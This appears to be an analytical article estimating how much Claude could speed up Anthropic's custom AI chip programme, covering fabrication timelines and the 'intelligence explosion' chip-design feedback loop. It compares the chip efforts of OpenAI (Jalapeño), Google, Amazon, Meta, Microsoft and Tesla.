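An investment account on X concluded, in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., that a team of 15 "is all it reportedly takes when the model does the design work". The Information reported that Claude was speeding up the work, which is a much weaker claim.

The required speed-up is easy to estimate. The invented project from the cost section had 300 engineers working for two years, or 600 years of work. Fifteen people supply 30 years of work in that time. If they had to do everything themselves, each would have to do the work of 20. If a design partner did 70% of the project, 180 years of work would remain, and each would have to do the work of six:

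$$\frac{600}{15 \times 2} = 20 \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 600}{15 \times 2} = 6$$

A factor of six may be possible for code and kernels, but it's much less plausible as an average over all the team's work, which includes negotiating with suppliers, choosing a process node and finding faults in physical chips.

The small size of Anthropic's chip team isn't good evidence of Claude's abilities. OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers in late 2024, when AI was far worse at chip design, because it also had a design partner. Anthropic planned from the start to rely on outside companies, and it is still hiring.

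Licensed blocks also help a small team design a complex chip. For example, the performance of the circuits at each end of a fast data link depends on details of the manufacturing process, and a vendor's version has already worked in other customers' chips. Claude might be able to design a new version, but Anthropic would have to manufacture it to be as sure that it works.

That assurance is worth paying for, because a bug that survives until after tape-out can cost up to $100 million, besides the delay. Suppose that a failure costs nine months, and that Claude saves one month of design work but makes a failure more likely. If the chance of failure rises by more than 11 percentage points, the expected delay is longer than the time saved:

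$$0.11 \times 9\ \text{months} \approx 1\ \text{month}$$

For this reason, Claude may be more valuable for checking the partner's work than for designing quickly. If Claude misses a bug, Anthropic is little worse off than it would have been without Claude, but finding a single real bug in time could save enough money to pay for the whole team for years.

### The months in the factory

No AI model can get a wafer through hundreds of manufacturing steps in a week. The more usual timetable for Anthropic's chip is 30 months from detailed design to customers. Here is how that changes if Claude makes the design work ten times as fast, and if it also finds enough bugs for the first version of the chip to succeed.

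| Stage | Usual | Design ten times as fast | Also right the first time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed design and verification | 12 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Manufacture of first samples | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Testing | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Manufacture of corrected version | 6 months | 6 months | none |
| Final testing and start of service | 3 months | 3 months | none |
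| Total | 30 months | 19.2 months | 10.2 months |

A tenfold speed-up in design makes the whole project only about 1.6 times as fast. Avoiding the second version saves almost as much time as the faster design. Claude could also shorten testing by working out which fault explains a failure and by having the software ready when the samples arrive. Manufacturing would still take six months, and Anthropic would still have to wait for its place at the foundry and its memory.

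The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the real number is probably much lower for a leading AI chip in 2026. OpenAI and Broadcom designed their chip unusually fast and still needed nine months.

### Can AI that designs chips speed up AI?

If AI designs better chips, those chips can train and run better AI, which can then design still better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) analysed this loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They distinguish it from a loop in which AI improves AI software and training methods, and from one in which AI and robots build more chip factories. They argue that each loop could accelerate progress, and that the effect would be strongest if all three ran together.

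Chip technology in their sense covers much more than the work of Anthropic's team. It includes the manufacturing processes of companies like TSMC and the machines those companies buy. An AI that only designs circuits would speed up one part of this and depend on human progress in the rest.

The usual reply is that manufacturing slows the loop down, and Davidson and colleagues largely agree. They expect the software loop to start first, since a better training method can be in use almost at once, while a new chip design has to go through a factory. The table above gives a sense of the delay. Suppose that every generation succeeds at the first attempt, with nine months for manufacture and testing, and that each new chip helps AI do the next design in half the time. If the first design takes 12 months, the generations take

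$$12+9=21,\quad 6+9=15,\quad 3+9=12,\quad 1.5+9=10.5\ \text{months}$$

The time per generation falls quickly at first but never drops below nine months. A company could start new designs more often than that and have several in the factory at once. But a design that begins before the previous chip arrives can't benefit from that chip.

New chips also replace old ones slowly. If a new design is 30% better and Anthropic replaces a quarter of its chips with it each year, its total computing power rises by only 7.5% in the first year (0.25 × 0.3). Anthropic adds far more than that by renting more chips.

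The loop is still important, because even one-year chip generations would add up to a large improvement over ten years, and AI may also find ways to speed up the factories. But one-year generations would make a sudden jump in AI progress through chip design unlikely in the next few years. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI. Software is a much faster way to do that, and Claude's work on kernels already does a little of it by getting more computing out of the chips Anthropic has today.

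## How have other AI companies' own chips turned out?

OpenAI, the closest comparison for Anthropic, also relies on other companies' data centres. Its first chip, Jalapeño, does well in the laboratory, but as of early December 2026 there seemed to be no reports of it serving customers. Older programmes range from Google's, which now supplies Anthropic, to Tesla's, which the company closed.

| Company and chip | Start | First chip | Partners | Position in late 2026 |
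| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, TPU | 2013 | In use around 2015 | Broadcom, MediaTek | Eighth generation shipping |
| Amazon, Inferentia and Trainium | Before 2018 | Inferentia in 2018, Trainium from 2020 | Marvell, Alchip | Third generation of Trainium |
| Microsoft, Maia | About 2019 | Introduced in 2023 | TSMC (manufacture) | Second generation in use, scale unclear |
| Meta, MTIA | 2020 | Rollout planned for 2022, then dropped | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands in use |
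| Tesla, Dojo | By 2021 | Shown in 2021 | TSMC (manufacture) | Closed in 2025, restart announced in 2026 |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | 2024 | Samples in 2026 | Broadcom, Celestica | First deployment due by the end of the year |

Most of the early dates come from Tom's Hardware and Tech Brew (2026).

### What OpenAI's nine months count

When OpenAI (2026) presented Jalapeño in June, it said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. In the announcement's opening summary, it called this period "design to production", which can't be right, because the chip wasn't in production yet.

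The chip taped out in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article based partly on a visit to OpenAI's laboratory. The nine months therefore began around February 2025. By then OpenAI had a chip team of 40 people under Richard Ho, a former Google TPU engineer, according to a Reuters report relayed by *Openai in house chip development* on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Reuters also reported that month that OpenAI expected to finalise its design within the year, so OpenAI must have done a good deal of thinking before the "initial design".

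| Counting from | Months to tape-out | Months to first use, if it comes in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second hardware employee joins, January 2024 | 22 | 35 |
| Design work begins, mid-2024 | about 16 | about 29 |
| OpenAI's "initial design", about February 2025 | 9 | 22 |

By late August, OpenAI had been working with actual chips for about three months, so the first samples must have arrived around May. That was six months after tape-out, the usual time for manufacturing.

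OpenAI says its own models helped it design the chip quickly. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI made the matrix multipliers 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8% smaller. Those reductions are useful, but OpenAI hasn't said how long the design would have taken without AI, and Broadcom's experience and ready-made components must have saved a lot of time too.

For Anthropic, 29 months is a better guide than nine. Starting between July and October 2026 would put the finish between December 2028 and March 2029, close to the April 2029 date in the usual timetable.

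### How good is the chip?

OpenAI tested Jalapeño with three openly available models and compared it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company reported 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput. To get this figure, it divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for Nvidia's chips. Multiplying by the rated power again gives the throughput per chip. For DeepSeek R1, the ratio is

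$$\frac{19{,}641 \times 0.7}{11{,}781 \times 1.4} \approx 0.83$$

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Jalapeño's advantage per watt | Jalapeño's throughput per chip (Nvidia = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

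On the two larger models, a Jalapeño chip does less work than an Nvidia chip, which has two processor dies to Jalapeño's one, but it uses half the power. That suits OpenAI, which has a greater shortage of electricity for its data centres than of money, according to Shan and colleagues. Jalapeño is also very fast for a single user, generating 700 tokens a second with DeepSeek R1, compared with 169 on the GB300.

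Shan and colleagues were impressed but listed several reservations. They watched the benchmark runs in the laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are much easier to handle than an agent's long conversations. GB200 and GB300 belong to an older generation than Nvidia's Rubin, which uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño and was starting to reach customers in August.

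Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño generated more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and about as many per dollar. Jalapeño did this without guessing tokens ahead, a technique that Rubin used in its tests, so it may still improve. But part of its cost advantage comes from Broadcom taking a lower margin than Nvidia, not from the chip's design. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, puts the cost at half that of a GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, but his company sells the chip, so his figure is less reliable than an independent measurement.

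It's also hard to say how much of the gain comes from co-design, because Jalapeño has newer memory and a newer process node than the GPUs in OpenAI's comparison. Shan and colleagues say Jalapeño isn't specialised for OpenAI's models, though it's often described that way. It runs other companies' models well. OpenAI also decided against separate chips for prefill and decode because the balance of work between the two keeps changing, and a fixed split would leave some chips idle while requests waited for others. Instead, the engineers focused on moving less data around the chip, which helps almost any language model.

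OpenAI has already sent a corrected version of its chip to the factory. Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt than the samples they saw. The first version worked but still needed a successor before volume production, which is consistent with the survey figures on first silicon.

### Is it in use yet?

In June, OpenAI planned to use its Jalapeño chip for customer queries later in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). By August, it was still qualifying the chip for production and expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

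Tan told investors in September that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on 2 August. Those chips were probably engineering samples rather than mass-produced units, since Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had only samples. They expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the chips arriving at the end of that year. In what seems to be the latest news, Roach (2026) reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, that OpenAI would keep the chips for itself for a good while. OpenAI can still narrowly meet its target for 2026.

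The plans for 2027 are much larger. Tan said OpenAI would deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño that year, and more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. Shan and colleagues describe a system of 128 chips that draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip with its share of the other equipment. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts is about a million chips:

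$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^9\ \text{W}}{1{,}250\ \text{W}} \approx 1.04\ \text{million}$$

OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips. Reaching a million chips from there by the end of 2027 would be remarkable for any chip programme, and data centre delays could prevent it even if Broadcom delivers on time.

OpenAI also had trouble financing its custom chip. The first phase costs about $18 billion, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*, which relays a report by The Information. That is 36 times the half billion dollars that designing an advanced chip can cost. Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft bought about 40% of the chips. Microsoft would then have put them in its own data centres and rented them to OpenAI, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD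 18bln financing snag*. An OpenAI manager called this dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message.

It isn't clear whether Microsoft agreed. The platform that Broadcom and its investment partners set up in June for Anthropic's TPUs is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, which may have made the question less urgent. Anthropic could perhaps finance its own chip the same way, but lenders know that TPUs work and that other companies would want them, which they can't know about a first chip from Anthropic.

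### Google and Amazon needed several generations

Google began work on the TPU in 2013 and put the first version, which could only run inference, into service about two years later. The TPU has taken more than a decade to reach its present scale.

Google's TPU is clearly a success, since Anthropic, a leading competitor, wants it in large quantities. Broadcom now ships the seventh generation in large numbers to both companies and has begun production shipments of the 8i, the newest TPU for serving users. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of the 8i in 2027 and add 10 gigawatts of TPUs in 2028. That would make Anthropic Broadcom's largest customer for custom chips.

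According to Tan, Broadcom has taken TPUs from definition to production without having to repeat a tape-out. If so, that is very unusual, since most first versions of chips fail. Tan also said Broadcom's 8i was shipping before the 8t, the training version Google is developing with MediaTek, even though work on the 8t started earlier. Because the chips are different, this isn't a clean comparison of Broadcom and MediaTek.

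Amazon launched Inferentia, its first AI chip, in 2018 and has made Trainium since 2020. It reached a very large scale only with the second generation of Trainium, and nearly a million of those chips were serving Claude by December 2025. Amazon says Trainium costs 30–40% less than equivalent Nvidia hardware for some workloads, according to Tom's Hardware. The figure is Amazon's own, but Anthropic's heavy use of the chip suggests that the savings are real.

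### Meta dropped two chips and kept going

Meta started developing its chip, MTIA, in 2020 and planned a full rollout for 2022, but then decided not to use it widely, according to TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*. Dataconomy says the reason was poor performance in small-scale testing, and that Meta then bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. Meta does seem to have dropped the chip after a small trial, although these accounts may all go back to Reuters. A 2023 Reuters story in The Star, *Meta announces AI training and inference chip project*, says Meta then began a more ambitious chip for both training and inference.

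Meta's chips did succeed at running recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Meta says in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) that it has put hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips into production. A newer version, MTIA 300, also trains these models. Meta (2026) says the chip's built-in network circuits make it better at training them than general-purpose GPUs.

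Meta has had more trouble with chips for language models. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had scrapped Olympus, its most advanced training chip. SemiAnalysis attributes the decision to an overly ambitious packaging and system design and to software that was far from ready. A replacement called Phoebe should reach tape-out in 2028, but some people at Meta think the company may cancel it too.

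A few weeks after the Olympus report, Meta announced a more cautious plan to release a new chip about every six months, changing only part of the design each time. Three of the chips fit the same racks, so Meta doesn't have to rebuild its data centres for each one. The shorter cycle should also help the chips keep up with changing models. Two chips designed mainly for language-model inference are due in 2027, and Tan expects Meta to deploy 3 gigawatts across three generations through 2028.

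Shan and colleagues nevertheless count Meta among the companies whose AI chip programmes haven't got off the ground. Meta uses its chips on a very large scale for recommendations, so this judgement is fair only for language models, which are all Anthropic needs a chip for.

### Delays at Microsoft and a closure at Tesla

Shan and colleagues say the same of Microsoft, which began its Maia programme around 2019 and introduced the first chip in 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that the next one would be at least six months late, partly because of design changes and staff turnover. It did slip to January 2026, when Microsoft introduced it as Maia 200 and said it was already running in a data centre in Iowa. Microsoft now has a working chip but no known deployment on the scale of Google's or Amazon's.

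In 2021, Tesla showed the first chip for Dojo, a computer for training its driving software. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Elon Musk had disbanded the Dojo team and that about 20 of its members had recently left for a start-up. Musk said it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two quite different chip designs, and that the company would concentrate on its car and robot chips, which could also do some training. In January 2026, he announced that Tesla would restart work on a third version of Dojo because the design of the AI5 car chip, which it had given priority, was in good shape.

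### What separates the successes from the rest

All six companies got working chips. This is partly a selection effect, because the public rarely hears of projects that fail before tape-out. Still, it suggests that making a working chip is easier than making one worth using in large numbers while Nvidia and others keep improving theirs.

A large, steady workload inside the company helps a great deal. Google, Amazon and Meta could each fill hundreds of thousands of chips, which spreads the design cost and gives engineers real work to test against. Anthropic also has such a workload. It plans to add 10 gigawatts of TPUs in 2028 alone, and a single gigawatt would take about 800,000 chips at Jalapeño's power draw. But Microsoft has a huge workload too, and Meta had one when its first chip failed, so a large workload isn't enough on its own.

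OpenAI's experience differs most from the older pattern in software. Tom's Hardware says software takes years to mature, and unfinished software contributed to Olympus's failure. But within two months, OpenAI got three open models it hadn't planned for to run fast on Jalapeño, with its coding agent Codex doing much of the programming. For some parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Anthropic should be able to do something similar with Claude, and it already has engineers who write kernels for four kinds of chip. This is probably its best reason to expect faster progress than Google or Amazon made. However, OpenAI has yet to show that such software works reliably on Jalapeño for millions of users.

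Anthropic has hired experienced engineers from both Google's and OpenAI's programmes, but its team is still small. The troubles at Microsoft and Tesla show how much damage departures can do, and a team of 15 would notice losing even two or three people.

A good design partner seems almost essential for a newcomer. Broadcom has worked on Google's TPU, Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's Jalapeño, and OpenAI could hardly have moved so quickly without it. But Broadcom couldn't stop Meta from choosing an overambitious design, because the customer decides what to build. Anthropic has said it will rely on partners but hasn't named one.

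Patience is the hardest condition to judge from outside. Meta dropped its first chip and kept developing others. OpenAI's second-generation chip is close to tape-out and a third is in development, though no one has reported that the first has served a customer. A company that paid for one design and waited for the results before starting another would fall a generation behind. Anthropic hasn't published a roadmap, so outsiders don't know whether it plans to pay for a second and third chip. It can afford them, but its contracts for other companies' chips make it easy to give up if the first is disappointing.

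Based on other companies' record, Anthropic will probably get a working chip if it stays with the project, but large-scale use before 2030 looks much less likely. OpenAI expects to need about three and a half years from the start of design work to its first million chips. Even if Anthropic matched that pace, it would not reach a million chips until early 2030.

### How much do data centres matter?

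Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all run their own data centres, so they can install a few hundred experimental chips, find the faults and add more when the chips are ready. DCD, citing Reuters, reported that Meta deployed a small number of its first training chips and would increase production if the tests went well. If a chip performs poorly, the owner can put GPUs in the same building.

A company that rents data center space, as OpenAI does, has to persuade its landlord to install its chips. Each Jalapeño system fills two racks, one for the chips and one for the ordinary processors that manage them, and has its own cabling and network switches. Only OpenAI knows how to program this equipment. That presumably explains part of the financing trouble, since a lender can't easily rent the chips to anyone else if OpenAI stops paying. Google and Amazon, by contrast, can rent spare chips to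 thousands of cloud customers.

But owning data centres didn't make Microsoft's programme fast or save Dojo, and Meta found enough work for hundreds of thousands of its chips without renting them out on a large scale. Being a cloud company therefore seems to matter less than having a reliable place to install the chips and someone willing to pay for them before they are proven.

Tan expects OpenAI and Anthropic to run their own data centres in the long term, and says Broadcom is already helping them do so. Anthropic could run a trial at the sites it is leasing more directly. It would still need to find operators willing to run an unfamiliar machine, and OpenAI's experience should show how difficult that is by the end of 2027.
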